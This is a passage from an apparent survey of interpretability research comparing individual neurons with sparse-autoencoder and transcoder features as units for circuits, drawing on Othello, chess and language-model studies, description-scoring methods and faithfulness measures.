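The exact figures are less certain than the ordering. An appendix to the same paper gives lower best scores for chess positions, 0.41 for coverage and 0.67 for reconstruction. For Othello, Cao, Hindupur and Ba (2026) point out in *From States to Dynamics* that the scoring program averages over 192 properties, including 64 for blank squares that always score zero. Coverage therefore can't exceed $128/192 = 0.667$. If the original Othello score of 0.52 has the same limit, it corresponds to an average F1 of 0.78 over the other 128 properties, and much of the apparent gap between SAE and probe comes from the scoring. The same problem would make little difference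 in chess, where blank is only one of 13 possible contents of a square.

### When a high score means little

Early in a chess game, many pieces are still on their starting squares, so one can guess much of the position from the number of moves alone. Karvonen and colleagues therefore left out pieces on their starting squares. Including them raised the reconstruction score of an SAE on layer 1 from 0.01 to 0.52, even though the chess model has very little board information at that layer.

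The same problem affects some of the strategic properties tested in chess. The table gives the F1 score of a linear probe, the best coverage by an SAE and, for comparison, the result for a randomly initialised model.

| Property | Probe | SAE | SAE, random model |
|---|---|---|---|
| The player to move is in check | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.13 |
| An en passant capture is legal | 0.96 | 0.90 | 0.06 |
| The player still has a queen | 1.00 | 0.96 | 0.93 |
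| The player can give check | 0.93 | 0.54 | 0.52 |
| The player is attacking two major pieces at once | 0.68 | 0.38 | 0.07 |
| A piece is pinned to its king | 0.67 | 0.33 | 0.25 |

The SAE's features for check and en passant are good evidence that it found something the model had learned. The queen feature scores just as high, but it isn't good evidence of this because an untrained network gives almost the same result. Players tend to lose their queens as the game goes on, so a feature that tracks the move number can score well.

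Pins and attacks on two pieces are hard to judge for another reason. Even the probes did badly on them, so the model may not represent these properties linearly, or at all. If it doesn't, an SAE's failure to find them shouldn't count against it.

### One board fact, several features

Karvonen and colleagues explain why the gap between coverage and reconstruction is large in both games. Many features detect a combination of pieces, such as a white pawn on e4 and a white knight on f3. When such a feature is on, the knight is almost certainly on f3, so its precision for the knight is high. But the knight is often on f3 without the pawn on e4, so its recall is low.

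Suppose a feature for the knight has a precision of 0.95 and a recall of 0.30. Its F1 score is

$$\frac{2 \times 0.95 \times 0.30}{0.95 + 0.30} \approx 0.46 .$$

Now suppose the dictionary has three such features, which are on in different positions. Out of 1,000 positions with the knight on f3, each feature catches 300 and adds about 16 false alarms. Together they catch 900, with about 47 false alarms. The precision is still 0.95, but the recall is now 0.90, so

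$$F_1 = \frac{2 \times 0.95 \times 0.90}{0.95 + 0.90} \approx 0.92 .$$

Coverage would give this dictionary 0.46 for the knight, while the rule behind reconstruction would detect it with an F1 of 0.92.

A circuit for the whole dataset needs three nodes to represent the knight's location, plus others for the cases those three miss, though a circuit for a single board position needs only one. Each feature also gets a lower average attribution score. If having the knight on f3 always changes the output by 1.0, a feature that is on in 30% of those positions has an average effect of only about 0.3 across them. It could rank below a feature for a less important fact that is on whenever that fact holds. The earlier example of a plural direction shared by four neurons had the same problem, except that those neurons split the effect on every prompt, whereas here different features carry it in different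 positions.

A combination feature can also represent several facts. The feature for the pawn and knight is one node, but a label that mentions only the knight would be incomplete.

In a master's thesis, *Interpreting Othello-Playing Transformers via Sparse Dictionary Learning*, Zhang (2026) studied a small transformer that plays Othello on a 6 × 6 board. Zhang set nine transcoder features in layer 4 to zero to try to make the model treat a square as if it didn't hold an opponent's disc. The probability of a move that would be legal only on the altered board rose from 0.02% to 7.37%, while zeroing an unrelated feature had no effect. But the total probability of the moves that were legal only on the real board fell only from 25.7% to 21.8%. In the single game that Zhang tested, the nine features therefore did not account for all of the model's information about the square.

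### Dictionary size and p-annealing

Karvonen and colleagues compared SAEs with 4,096 and 8,192 features. The larger SAEs did better on coverage and board reconstruction. The two sizes did not differ on standard measures, which compare the number of active features with how well the SAE's output preserves the model's predictions.

They also introduced a training method called p-annealing. The usual sparsity penalty adds up the feature activations. Theirs raises each activation to a power $p$ first,

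$$\lambda \sum_i f_i(x)^p,$$

and lowers $p$ from 1 to 0.2 during training. At $p = 1$, one feature with activation 1 costs as much as two features with activation 0.5. At $p = 0.2$, the single feature still costs 1 but the pair costs $2 \times 0.5^{0.2} \approx 1.74$, so training has more reason to use fewer features. The change also reduces shrinkage. Doubling an activation doubles its penalty when $p = 1$, but raises it by only 15% when $p = 0.2$.

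Starting at a low $p$ worked badly because training tends to get stuck in poor solutions. The researchers therefore start with a higher $p$, which is easier to optimize, and lower it gradually, adjusting $\lambda$ to keep the penalty's overall strength roughly constant. Baseline SAEs trained this way had better coverage than those trained the ordinary way and roughly matched gated SAEs, which need 50% more computation to run.

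Later results suggest that the choice of method matters less for these scores. *Learning Multi-Level Features with Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) compares five designs, including p-annealing and a newer one that trains nested dictionaries of several sizes. The designs' best scores on the chess model were similar. They may be equally good, or a model with only 512 dimensions may be too easy a test to separate them.

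### Tracing features through a small Othello model

Karvonen and colleagues evaluated dictionaries one layer at a time. In *Dictionary Learning Improves Patch-Free Circuit Discovery in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2024), He, Ge and colleagues connected features across layers to form circuits. They trained a six-layer Othello model with 1.2 million parameters, and trained dictionaries on its token embeddings and the output of every attention and MLP block.

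To find out why a feature is active, they calculate how much each earlier feature contributes to it. This is simple for the part of attention that copies information, once the attention weights are fixed. For an MLP block, they treat each neuron's nonlinearity $z\,\sigma(z)$ as multiplication by a constant, much as RelP does. If an earlier feature has activation $f_k$ and direction $d_k$, its approximate contribution to a later feature with encoder direction $e$ is

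$$e \cdot W_{\text{out}} \big[ (W_{\text{in}} f_k d_k) \odot \sigma(W_{\text{in}} x) \big],$$

where $x$ is the block's whole input and $\odot$ multiplies entry by entry. The method needs no ablation, which avoids putting the model in states it would never reach in a game.

One of their examples shows how the model recognises that a disc has changed colour. Three features in the first attention block each represent a disc from one of three consecutive moves, and the discs lie in a straight line. The attention heads add information about which player each disc belongs to. The MLP block in the next layer combines the three features like an AND gate, activating a feature for the flipped disc when the middle disc has one player's discs on both sides. Each step corresponds to part of the rule for flipping, which makes this one of the more readable feature circuits in the literature.

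He et al. also checked their approximation against direct patching, which removes one earlier feature at a time from the MLP block's input and measures the change in the later feature. For 180 features, they compared the five most important contributors according to each method. The average overlap, the number of features on both lists divided by the number on either, was 0.68. Two lists of five that share four features have an overlap of $4/6 \approx 0.67$, so the two methods' lists typically shared about four features.

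The approximation fails for some OR gates. For example, a unit that computes $1 - \text{ReLU}(1 - a - b)$ outputs 1 if either input is 1. When both are 1, the ReLU's input is $-1$ and its output is zero, so the approximation gives neither $a$ nor $b$ any credit. Removing one input at a time also gives them no credit, because the other input keeps the output at 1. This could matter a great deal in Othello, where a move is legal if at least one of several lines traps a disc.

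Redundancy was also a problem. The researchers traced another attention feature, which represents the contents of six squares. Its three largest contributors together covered all six squares but accounted for only a small part of the feature's activation. Most of the rest came from other features with the same or nearly the same meaning. Even in this small model, about 1,000 features were active at each position in the move list.

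A reader could still understand the circuit by grouping the redundant features, as Ameisen and colleagues did with their supernodes. But He and colleagues did not ablate everything outside their circuits, so they have no faithfulness scores. They also did not build neuron circuits for comparison.

### Neurons that detect lines of discs

In *OthelloGPT learned a bag of heuristics*, Lin, Schonbrun and colleagues (2024) looked for the rules of Othello in individual neurons. They listed all 1,036 patterns that can make a move legal. Each pattern is an empty square followed by a straight line of the opponent's discs and then one of the player's own. Every square has 15 to 18 such patterns.

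Researchers treated each MLP neuron in OthelloGPT as a detector that is on when its activation exceeds a threshold. On 60,000 positions, 610 neurons matched a group of patterns with an F1 score above 0.99. Each of these neurons is on when any pattern in its group is present, and all the patterns in a group make the same move legal. In layers 4 to 6 alone, such neurons covered 75.2% of the patterns. Lowering the F1 cutoff to 0.9 and including neurons that respond to more than one move raised the figure to 90.6%.

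Ablating one of these neurons in layers 3 to 6 lowered the probability of the move it detects by 1.5% on average and changed the probabilities of other moves by only 0.03%. In the last layer, ablation raised the detected move's probability by 15%. Lin and colleagues suggest that the last layer evens out the probabilities, since every legal move was equally likely in the training games. A circuit that left out these neurons might predict legal moves well but miss part of how the model sets their probabilities.

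Neurons also help compute the board state. For example, when a player has just moved to a4, and b4 and c4 are occupied, one rule in the early layers marks b4, c4 and d4 as belonging to that player. The rule is sometimes wrong about b4 and c4, and later layers correct it. The researchers found many signs of rules that cancel or correct each other, and concluded that the model probably combines many local shortcuts instead of following one compact algorithm.

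The 610 neurons and the SAE's coverage of 0.52 are not directly comparable because they come from different tests. Karvonen and colleagues tested whether a feature in the residual stream tracks the contents of one square, while Lin and colleagues tested whether an MLP neuron tracks the lines that make one move legal. A perfect detector of either kind would do poorly on the other test.

### Writing a rule for each neuron

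Singh and colleagues automated the search by training a decision tree for each neuron to predict its activation from the contents of the squares, the last move and the discs it flipped. A tree of depth four uses at most four yes-or-no tests for each prediction, so it is easy to turn into a rule, such as "this square is empty, the next is theirs and the one after is mine". In layer 5, the trees explained more than 70% of the variance in activation for 913 of the 2,048 neurons. The others might depend on longer rules or on quantities that a short list of tests can't capture, or they might work only in groups.

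To check that the trees describe what the neurons do, the researchers replaced the activations of all the well-explained neurons in several layers with the trees' predictions. The model still predicted legal moves accurately. Its accuracy dropped sharply when they instead set the same neurons to their average values, so the trees had captured information the model uses to predict legal moves.

In a second experiment, the researchers tested individual rules. For each square, they chose two patterns that make a move there legal, one diagonal and one along a row or column. They set the neurons for one pattern to zero, then compared positions where only that pattern was present with positions where only the other was. The results below leave out the 12 squares around the centre, where the effects were less specific.

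| Effect on the move | Ablated pattern present | Other pattern present |
|---|---|---|
| Average fall in its logit | 1.85 | 0.68 |
| Probability falls below 10% of its original value | 34.4% of cases | 7.9% |
| Probability falls below 1% of its original value | 7.7% of cases | 0.8% |

The neurons clearly matter more for their own pattern. But in about two thirds of cases the move kept more than a tenth of its probability, so the model usually had other ways to detect that the move was legal. By the measures used for language models, these sets of neurons are specific but far from complete.

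In *Exploring how OthelloGPT computes its world model*, Maar (2025) tested a theory of how the MLP blocks calculate which discs flip and found it was wrong. He takes this as mild evidence against the idea that individual neurons carry out interpretable rules. He also found that attention copies the colour of each disc from earlier moves. A circuit made only of neurons would leave out this step, just as the neuron circuits for verb agreement left out attention.

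OthelloGPT may also be unusually favorable to neurons as circuit units. Lin and colleagues point out that 25 million parameters is a lot for such a simple game. A model with spare neurons can devote a separate neuron to each of many patterns. Language models have far more to represent, so we can't reliably estimate the share of interpretable neurons in Llama or Gemma from the share in OthelloGPT.

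### Neurons and features on the same chess test

Yang, Venhoff and colleagues (2025), in *Mixture of Experts Made Intrinsically Interpretable*, made a more direct comparison by measuring the coverage of hidden MLP neurons. They trained several eight-layer chess models with MLP blocks of different widths and scored the neurons in layer 6. For comparison, they trained an SAE on the residual stream of the model with the usual width.

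| Units | Number of units | Coverage |
|---|---|---|
| SAE features, model of usual width | 4,096 | 0.45 |
| Hidden neurons, model four times as wide | 8,192 | 0.53 |

The two set-ups had a similar total number of parameters, so when the model's design can be changed, widening its MLP blocks may be a better use of parameters than adding an SAE afterwards. Making the neurons' activations sparser, either with a ReLU or by keeping only the largest, usually raised coverage further.

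The result is less favourable to neurons for someone studying an existing model. Neurons overtook the SAE only as the researchers widened the MLP blocks, so the SAE still scored higher than the neurons in the model it was trained on. The wide model also had twice as many units as the SAE. Coverage takes the best unit for each property, so having more units helps raise the score, as Karvonen and colleagues saw when they doubled the size of their dictionaries.

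The test is also biased against neurons. The residual stream carries information from every earlier layer, while the hidden neurons of layer 6 hold only what that block computes. Neurons in other layers might encode some of the squares that the layer 6 neurons don't. An SAE trained on the same hidden activations would have been a fairer comparison.

Cao and colleagues compared SAE features with the raw residual stream of OthelloGPT on a different task, detecting illegal moves without labels. They measured how far the activation moves from one turn to the next and looked for unusual changes. An illegal move scored as more unusual than a legal one 68% of the time with the raw activations, and about 75% of the time with the features of a gated SAE, the best of eight designs. The method uses all 8,192 features at once, so the improvement doesn't depend on any single feature being a good unit.

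### Are features clearer than neurons in Othello?

Zhang's thesis argues that sparse autoencoder features are better circuit units than neurons. Zhang trained transcoders and SAEs for every layer of the 6 × 6 model, then fitted decision trees to the features, as Singh and colleagues had done with neurons. In the first layer, 58.1% of the transcoder features matched a rule with an F1 score above 0.99. Zhang contrasts this with the trees fitted to neurons, which explained at most about 80% of the variance, and attributes the difference to superposition.

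The two measures are not equivalent. F1 depends only on whether the tree predicts when a unit is on, while explained variance also depends on how strongly it is on. Suppose a unit is off in half of all positions, and in the other half its activation is 1 or 3 with equal probability. A tree that knows exactly when the unit is on has an F1 score of 1. But its best prediction for the activation is 2, which is off by 1 every time. The variance of the activation is 1.5 and the average squared error is 0.5, so the tree explains

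$$1 - \frac{0.5}{1.5} \approx 67\%$$

of the variance. This unit would pass Zhang's strictest test and fail Singh's.

Zhang's trees could also use up to ten questions and draw on about 700 descriptions of the position, compared with four questions and 320 descriptions for the neurons. The models and board sizes differ too. Lin and colleagues had already found 610 neurons with F1 scores above 0.99 in the larger model without using a dictionary. This is hard to reconcile with the idea that superposition keeps neurons from being so interpretable.

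The comparison also depends on the layer. Singh and colleagues found their clearest neurons in layers 5 and 6 of eight, where the model computes which moves are legal. Zhang's features were clearest in the first layer and became much harder to describe towards the final layer.

| Layer of the 6 × 6 model | Transcoder features with F1 above 0.99 | Features active per token | Features needed to preserve accuracy |
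|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 58.1% | 14 | 291 |
| 1 | 16.7% | 10 | 205 |
| 2 | 10.4% | 17 | 743 |
| 3 | 4.9% | 19 | 301 |
| 4 | 4.1% | 30 | 265 |
| 5 | 1.8% | 228 | 800 |

Many of the clear features in early layers record simple facts, for example that nobody has played on a certain square yet. These facts are easy to describe but explain little about how the model applies the rules.

For the last column, Zhang removed the least active features until the model's accuracy began to fall. In two of the six layers, the transcoder needed more features than the 512 neurons in the MLP block. Except in the last layer, few features are active at a time, which makes an explanation of one move shorter. But an account of how a layer handles every game may need at least as many features as neurons.

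## Which units are easier to explain

Researchers can check a unit's label in an Othello model against the known board. Language models have no equivalent record, so people or other language models have to judge whether a unit has a clear meaning. Early judgements favoured SAE features by a wide margin, but in late 2026 researchers at Goodfire and Anthropic reported that neurons in recent models are much easier to explain than those judgements had suggested.

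### Human ratings

Bricken and colleagues argued in 2023 that the neuron is not a natural unit for human understanding. An annotator used a rubric to score neurons and SAE features from their one-layer transformer out of 14. The median feature scored 12, while the median neuron scored 0, meaning the annotator could form no hypothesis about it. The SAE was trained on the activations of these same hidden neurons, so the choice of neurons can't explain the gap. But a one-layer model may be a poor guide to larger ones.

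Marks and colleagues asked crowdworkers to rate the interpretability of random features, random neurons, features from their circuits and neurons from their neuron circuits, all in Pythia-70M. The crowdworkers rated features significantly more interpretable than neurons. They also rated features from the circuits above random ones, which is encouraging for circuit research because attribution selects units for their effect, not their interpretability.

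However, as in the size comparison, none of these "neurons" was a hidden MLP neuron. Marks and colleagues collected no ratings for Gemma-2-2B, where the neuron circuits were 100 times larger. They cited an evaluation that found the Gemma Scope features about as interpretable as those of other leading SAEs, but it did not compare them with neurons.

### Scoring a written description

People can't rate hundreds of thousands of units by hand. In *Language Models Can Explain Neurons in Language Models* (2023), Bills, Cammarata and colleagues at OpenAI automated the work:

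1. Show a language model some texts, marked with the unit's activation on each token.
2. Have it write a short description of what the unit responds to.
3. Give a second model only the description and a text, and have it predict the activation on each token.
4. Score the description by how well the predicted activations $\hat{s}$ match the real ones $s$.

The usual score is the correlation,

$$\text{score} = \frac{\text{Cov}(s, \hat{s})}{\sigma_s\, \sigma_{\hat{s}}},$$

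which is 1 for a perfect linear match and 0 for a useless description. A score of 0.7 sounds high, but squaring it shows that the predictions account for only about half of the variance. A cheaper version, called detection, asks a judge model only whether the unit fires somewhere in a passage.

Cammarata recalled in 2026 that about 1.7% of neurons were interpretable by the project's most generous measure. But a low score can mean that the unit has no simple meaning, that the model describing it missed the pattern, or that a second model misapplied a good description. Scores for the same neurons can therefore rise as the describing models improve.

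In *Transcoders Beat Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretability*, Paulo, Shabalin and Belrose (2025) also used automated scores to compare dictionaries, and found that transcoder features were significantly more interpretable than SAE features trained on the same model and data. The lower scores that Ameisen and colleagues reported for neurons are harder to draw conclusions from, because they depended on how many of the neurons' weaker activations the researchers discarded.

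### What the strongest examples leave out

Most descriptions start from the texts that activate a unit most strongly, which can make the unit look simpler than it is. Suppose a neuron fires 1,000 times in a corpus. In 100 cases the text is about ships and the activation is 10. In the other 900 the texts have nothing obvious in common and the activation is 2. Anyone who reads only the top 20 examples will label it a ship neuron.

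| Measure | Share that "ships" accounts for |
|---|---|
| Top 20 examples | 100% |
| All firings | 10% |
| Total activation | 36% |
| Total squared activation | 74% |

Which of these figures is most relevant depends on the circuit's task. The label may be all a reader needs if the task involves ships, but it will mislead them if the task depends on the 900 weaker firings.

This problem is probably worse for neurons, which tend to have many more weak activations than features. A rating based on top examples may therefore leave out more of a neuron's behaviour than a feature's. A rating based on all activations will penalise neurons for activity that may hardly affect the output.

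A neuron's explanation can also change with the dataset, as Bolukbasi and colleagues found in 2021. For example, a neuron labeled "ships" using one corpus will get a different label using another that has no texts about ships. Shone and Dunlap list this finding among the reasons researchers gave up on neurons.

### Cammarata's case for neurons

In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, Cammarata re-examined InceptionV1, the image model that is the source of the best-known polysemantic neurons. One of these neurons responded to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. Cammarata now thinks it detects a V shape they share, according to *Media Monitor* (2026), which summarised an MIT Technology Review article.

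Retraining the model gave more informative evidence. Almost none of the neurons in the original model's last layer were easy to interpret. Cammarata kept the size and training data the same but added architectural improvements that other researchers had since developed to help deep layers learn. In the retrained model, 99–100% of the neurons in that layer were easy to interpret.

Cammarata also trained versions across a 300-fold range of sizes. Neurons in the smaller networks covered broader categories, such as one neuron for many kinds of car where a larger network had a neuron for each kind. If superposition caused polysemantic neurons, each neuron in a smaller network should have combined more unrelated things, because a smaller network has less room. This is a good test because the two explanations predict different results, but it used image models, and a language model has to represent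 a much wider range of things.

Cammarata proposes that most apparent polysemanticity in language models comes from "recursive generalization", in which a neuron gradually starts responding to things related to what it already detects. One neuron began by detecting the letters "iy", grew to detect "diy" and then responded to "do it yourself", which doesn't contain those letters. Someone who saw only the final neuron might think its inputs were unrelated.

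In preliminary audits of Qwen3-32B, about 90% of neuron poles had one main job, often with small related offshoots, about 7% had two related jobs, and 2–4% were not yet understood. Cammarata stresses that the 90% figure depends on how weak an activation one counts. For example, a neuron for the Titanic also activates weakly on voyages in general and on other technologies of the period. Counting weaker activations tends to add related jobs more than arbitrary ones.

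The 90% figure also refers to poles, not whole neurons. If 90% of poles have one job and a neuron's two poles are independent, then both poles have one job each in $0.9^2 = 81\%$ of neurons. Those neurons could still have two different jobs, one per sign. This matters little for a circuit on a single prompt, where each neuron has only one sign at each position, but a node may need two labels across a whole dataset.

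A harder problem is deciding what counts as related. People are good at finding links between things once they have seen them together, as with cats and cars. It is worth testing whether judges would find links just as readily between inputs taken from two different neurons. Without that control, some of the 90% could reflect the judges' skill at finding links.

### Reading what a neuron writes

Anthropic's study by Shone and Dunlap avoids part of this difficulty by looking at what a neuron adds to the residual stream as well as what activates it. Neuron 2760 in layer 28 of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct is active both for a question about a password-cracking tool and for one about the author of the fourth Gospel. In both cases it makes the token "John" more likely (the tool is called John the Ripper, and the author is John), although it looks polysemantic if judged only by its inputs.

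The neuron's automated description, from the collection Choi and colleagues (2024) published with *Scaling Automatic Neuron Description*, covers only when the neuron is active and doesn't mention John. Arora and colleagues found that the descriptions of their agreement and addition neurons also often missed the role that mattered for the task. Such descriptions can make a neuron circuit look less readable than it is.

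Shone and Dunlap interpreted the outputs with the Jacobian lens, or J-lens. A Jacobian is a matrix of derivatives that here records how small changes at one layer affect later ones. The lens averages these matrices over many token positions to get one linear map per layer, which researchers use to read which concepts a vector represents. Shone and Dunlap then tested their readings by switching neurons off or moving their outputs to other layers.

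Their main result is that a neuron contributes two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or fewer of the sampled cases. Because this is a share of cases rather than of neurons, a neuron that added "cat" in some texts and "car" in others would not raise this percentage. Rarely contributing two concepts at once is a weaker property than having one meaning, but it is close to what a circuit explanation requires, because the reader wants to know what each neuron does on the prompts in question.

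They also found that a neuron's output keeps roughly the same meaning across most layers. If the meaning changed at every layer, someone reading a circuit would have to reinterpret each output for every layer that used it. A stable meaning also makes it easier to recognize and group neurons in different layers that promote the same thing.

The lens itself introduces errors. Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026), in *Circuits Updates*, report that some token positions contribute very noisy gradients, which corrupt the average. Their improved lens sorts activations into clusters, fits a separate Jacobian to each, and learns to discard the clusters that give poor readings. In their tests, it identified the intermediate steps in a model's reasoning more reliably. Some of the readings in the neuron study may have been wrong because of this noise, though the interventions should have exposed those that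 implied a clear effect.

Shone and Dunlap then tested whether their interpretations of neurons were useful. They chose neurons by what activates them and what they add, without using labelled training examples. These neurons generally detected harmful text better than keyword or similarity search, but usually less well than classifiers trained on labels. Using neurons to steer the model's behaviour worked about as well as using trained methods. Interpretations of neurons can therefore have practical uses, as Marks and colleagues had shown for interpretations of features with SHIFT.

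### Descriptions that predict a neuron's behaviour

Tigges and colleagues tested neuron descriptions more strictly in Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a newer model than those in the circuit benchmarks. AI agents ran experiments on each neuron before describing it, and their descriptions then had to pass three tests.

| Test | Result |
|---|---|
| A judge predicts whether the neuron fires in a passage, compared with random text | 95% accuracy |
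| A model simulates the neuron's strong activations token by token | Undoes 73% of the restorable damage from ablating the neuron |
| A model writes text to activate the neuron | Stronger activation than anything in a 10-billion-token corpus |

The first result is less impressive than it looks, because random text is easy to rule out. Suppose the neuron fires in one passage out of 1,000, and the judge is wrong 5% of the time, both on passages where it fires and on passages where it doesn't. Among 100,000 passages, the judge would correctly pick about 95 of the 100 where the neuron fires and wrongly pick about 4,995 others, so fewer than 2% of its picks would be right. The description "a ship" might do very well against random text but fail to separate ships from trains.

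The simulation test is more useful for circuits because it measures what the description is worth to the model. The researchers ablate a neuron, which raises the model's loss, and then replace its missing activations with simulated ones. Write $L_{\text{ablated}}$ for the loss without the neuron, $L_{\text{simulated}}$ for the loss with the simulated activations and $L_{\text{best}}$ for the lowest loss that the test could restore. Then

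$$\text{Recovery} = \frac{L_{\text{ablated}} - L_{\text{simulated}}}{L_{\text{ablated}} - L_{\text{best}}} .$$

If ablation raised the loss to 2.100 and the best possible restoration brought it back to 2.020, a recovery of 73% would mean a loss of about 2.042. Unlike correlation, this measure counts only errors that affect the model's output. Singh and colleagues had used the same idea in OthelloGPT when they replaced neurons with decision trees.

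Tigges and colleagues also grouped each neuron's activations into "modes" according to which earlier neurons drive them and how later parts of the model use the result. Most neurons had only one mode, or one that mattered far more than the rest. Grouping activations this way suits circuit work better than grouping texts by topic, because texts on different subjects can activate a neuron through the same mechanism. They accept that some neurons are polysemantic.

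All of this applies mainly to strong activations. Neurons in this model have most of their effect when their activation is above the 97th percentile or below the 3rd, and the descriptions are most precise there. When Tigges and colleagues ablated the weakest 92.2% of activations in the model's expert blocks, the loss rose by only 2.9%. This reasonably addresses the worry about top examples for predicting text on average, but it doesn't show that weak activations are unimportant for any particular circuit.

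### Replies to the case for neurons

inneratom-ai questioned how far the Qwen result extends. The model is a mixture of experts, in which a component called a router sends each token to a few of many small MLP blocks. One further block, the shared expert, processes every token, and Tigges and colleagues left it untouched. Counting it, the model kept about 18% of its active neurons, not 7.8%. Ranking all the neurons together brought the share needed down to 12%.

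Routing may also make neurons look more selective, because an expert's neurons receive only the tokens that the router sends them, and these may already be similar. In two other mixture-of-experts models, inneratom-ai grouped the same tokens with a standard clustering algorithm instead of the router, and the neurons looked almost as selective, so much of their apparent selectivity came from sorting the tokens. The check has not been run on the Qwen model, where a token's identity has less influence on its route. inneratom-ai has also promised a labelling study to test the 90% estimate.

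*Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability* (testingthewaters, 2026) asks which texts the Goodfire results depend on. Interpretability is most valuable when a model does something unexpected, so the post proposes testing descriptions on nonsense, jailbreaks and patterns that the model has to learn from the prompt. It also suggests that an explanation should predict the model's behaviour better than reading the prompt does. SAE features should meet the same standard, since researchers usually label them from ordinary text too.

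Other researchers doubted that the essay changed much. *Media Monitor* reports that Chris Potts of Stanford considered it little more than a hunch, and that Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind found the work interesting but didn't think it significantly changed the big picture. Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center estimated that people understand less than 0.01% of a leading model's internals. Cammarata agreed that it is still unclear how much combinations of neurons matter.

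How units combine matters a great deal for circuits. Someone could accurately describe each of the six neurons that Shilov and colleagues found for words after "an" and still miss that the neurons back each other up. But the group is easy to describe, because 99.7% of the 20,339 prompts on which the full group passed the causal tests ended in the article "an".

The 2026 results make it hard to argue that neurons are generally unreadable. But they don't show that neurons are as readable as features, because the 90%, 95% and 73% figures describe only neurons. A fair comparison would select hidden neurons and transcoder features from the same circuits by their effect on the output, and use the same describer, judge and range of activations for both.

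### Readable circuits that may be wrong

An explanation can be clear without being true. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (Méloux, Dirupo and colleagues, 2025) is named after a study that showed pictures of people to a dead salmon in a brain scanner. The standard analysis found brain regions that seemed to predict emotions. Méloux, Dirupo and colleagues point out that probes, SAEs and even causal analyses can likewise produce plausible explanations for neural networks with random weights. They recommend testing every finding against explicit alternatives.

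Models designed to be readable raise the same problem. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (2025), Gao, Rajaram and colleagues at OpenAI trained small transformers on Python code while forcing most of the weights to be zero. Each neuron then has few enough connections that a person can follow them all. For each of several simple tasks, they searched for the smallest set of nodes that still did the task well when they mean-ablated all the others.

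One task was to close a string with the same kind of quotation mark that opened it. In the resulting circuit, one neuron detects quotation marks and another distinguishes single from double ones. An attention head uses the first neuron to find the opening mark and the second to copy its type. This explanation uses no dictionary and covers the connections as well as the nodes, which few explanations of neuron or feature circuits in ordinary models do. But at a given size, sparser models predict text less well, and the researchers had difficulty keeping models readable beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights.

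The February 2026 post *weight sparse circuits may be interpretable yet unfaithful* is about these models. Its objection applies because the search does not require a node to have the same function in the circuit as in the full model.

An invented example shows how this can happen. Let $x$ be 1 for a plural subject and $-1$ for a singular one. Let $c$ be 1 in statements and $-1$ in questions, which make up 5% of the prompts. One unit computes $a = xc$, another computes $b = c$, and the model's preference for the plural verb is their product:

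$$ab = xc^2 = x .$$

The full model is always right. If we keep only $a$ and replace $b$ with its average, $0.95 - 0.05 = 0.9$, the preference becomes $0.9\,xc$. If singular and plural subjects are equally common, the circuit's faithfulness is $0.9 \times 0.9 = 0.81$. Ablating $a$ destroys the model's performance, so completeness is 0, the ideal score. A reader looking at the examples would see that $a$ is positive for plural subjects 95% of the time and label it "plural subject". Yet the one-unit circuit chooses the wrong verb in every question.

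To find the mistake, a researcher has to use the label to predict how an intervention will change the full model's output, and then test that prediction, preferably on prompts unlike those used to find the circuit. The ratings and the two ablation scores would not reveal it. Shilov and colleagues ran this kind of check on nine neurons that appeared to detect the plural ending "-s". If the label is right, removing them should make the model treat a plural noun as singular. Removing them changed the model's top prediction after "Finally, some NGOs" from "are" to "leaders", as if the text had read "some NGO".

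## How the dictionary changes the result

A feature circuit depends on the SAE's dictionary as well as on the model. If researchers retrain the SAE or choose a larger one, the circuit may have different nodes even though the model hasn't changed. Neuron circuits don't vary in this way, so faults in dictionaries matter when deciding which unit is better.

A few experiments changed the dictionary, or removed part of its output, and measured the effect on circuits. Most experiments examined only the dictionary, so any conclusions about circuits drawn from them are inferences.

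| Fault or choice | Likely effect on a circuit | Direct evidence from circuits |
|---|---|---|
| Reconstruction error | Performance depends on nodes nobody can read | Faithfulness with and without error terms |
| General features that stay silent on some words | Missing nodes, or many extra ones | Attribution scores on one task |
| Features that change with the random seed | Different nodes after retraining | None from the main studies of seeds |
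| Dictionary size | Different node counts and labels | Agreement circuits from two sizes of SAE, with little difference |
| Type of dictionary | More or less of the computation left in error terms | Replacement scores for attribution graphs |

### What the error terms carry

A circuit can be faithful even if nobody can interpret its nodes. If an SAE always output zero, its error term would be the whole activation. A circuit made of all the error nodes would then explain nothing, but it would have a faithfulness of 1 with only 19 nodes per token in Pythia-70M.

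Real circuits are less extreme. If a circuit scores 0.80 with its error nodes and 0.30 without them, its features preserve 0.30 by themselves. The other 0.50 depends on the error nodes, either alone or in combination with the features. The survey *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026) notes that the interpretable part of the agreement circuits Marks and colleagues found depends on an uninterpreted remainder.

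A replication in Gemma-2-2B investigated what that remainder contains, using sentences such as "The girls that the assistants hate". The researchers mean-ablated the residual-stream error terms at the last word, in all but the last two layers, and faithfulness fell to 0.13. When they kept the error terms ablated but restored the 25 most important features in layers 18 and 19 to their normal values, faithfulness rose to between 0.75 and 0.85.

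The error terms in earlier layers therefore seem to carry information that the model later represents with features the SAEs can find. The researchers suspected that the model builds some features gradually over several layers and SAEs capture only the finished version. But the SAEs could also have missed ordinary features in the earlier layers. The experiment can't distinguish these explanations, because restoring the later features supplies the missing information regardless of how the earlier layers represented it.

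The replication also found that an average can hide failures. It calculated faithfulness for each prompt separately, which gives extreme values when the model barely prefers either verb. If the logit difference is 0.2 for the full model, 0.1 with everything ablated and 0.5 for the circuit, the faithfulness is $0.4/0.1 = 4$. A circuit of about 1,000 nodes had an average faithfulness of 0.83 on all prompts but only 0.53 on those where the model clearly preferred the right verb. On those prompts, it worked well about half the time and failed almost completely on most of the rest. Marks and colleagues averaged the logit differences before dividing, which avoids the extreme values but would still hide such a split.

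Some of the faithfulness lost by removing error terms comes from choosing the wrong features. Rezaei Jafari and colleagues found that feature circuits without attention and MLP error nodes were more faithful when they selected the nodes with RelP instead of integrated gradients. Better dictionaries seem to help too. Marks and colleagues noticed that error nodes generally accounted for a smaller share of the total effect in circuits built from better SAEs, and suggested using that share to measure SAE quality. Their observation was informal, but it is the most direct link anyone has reported between dictionary quality and circuit quality.

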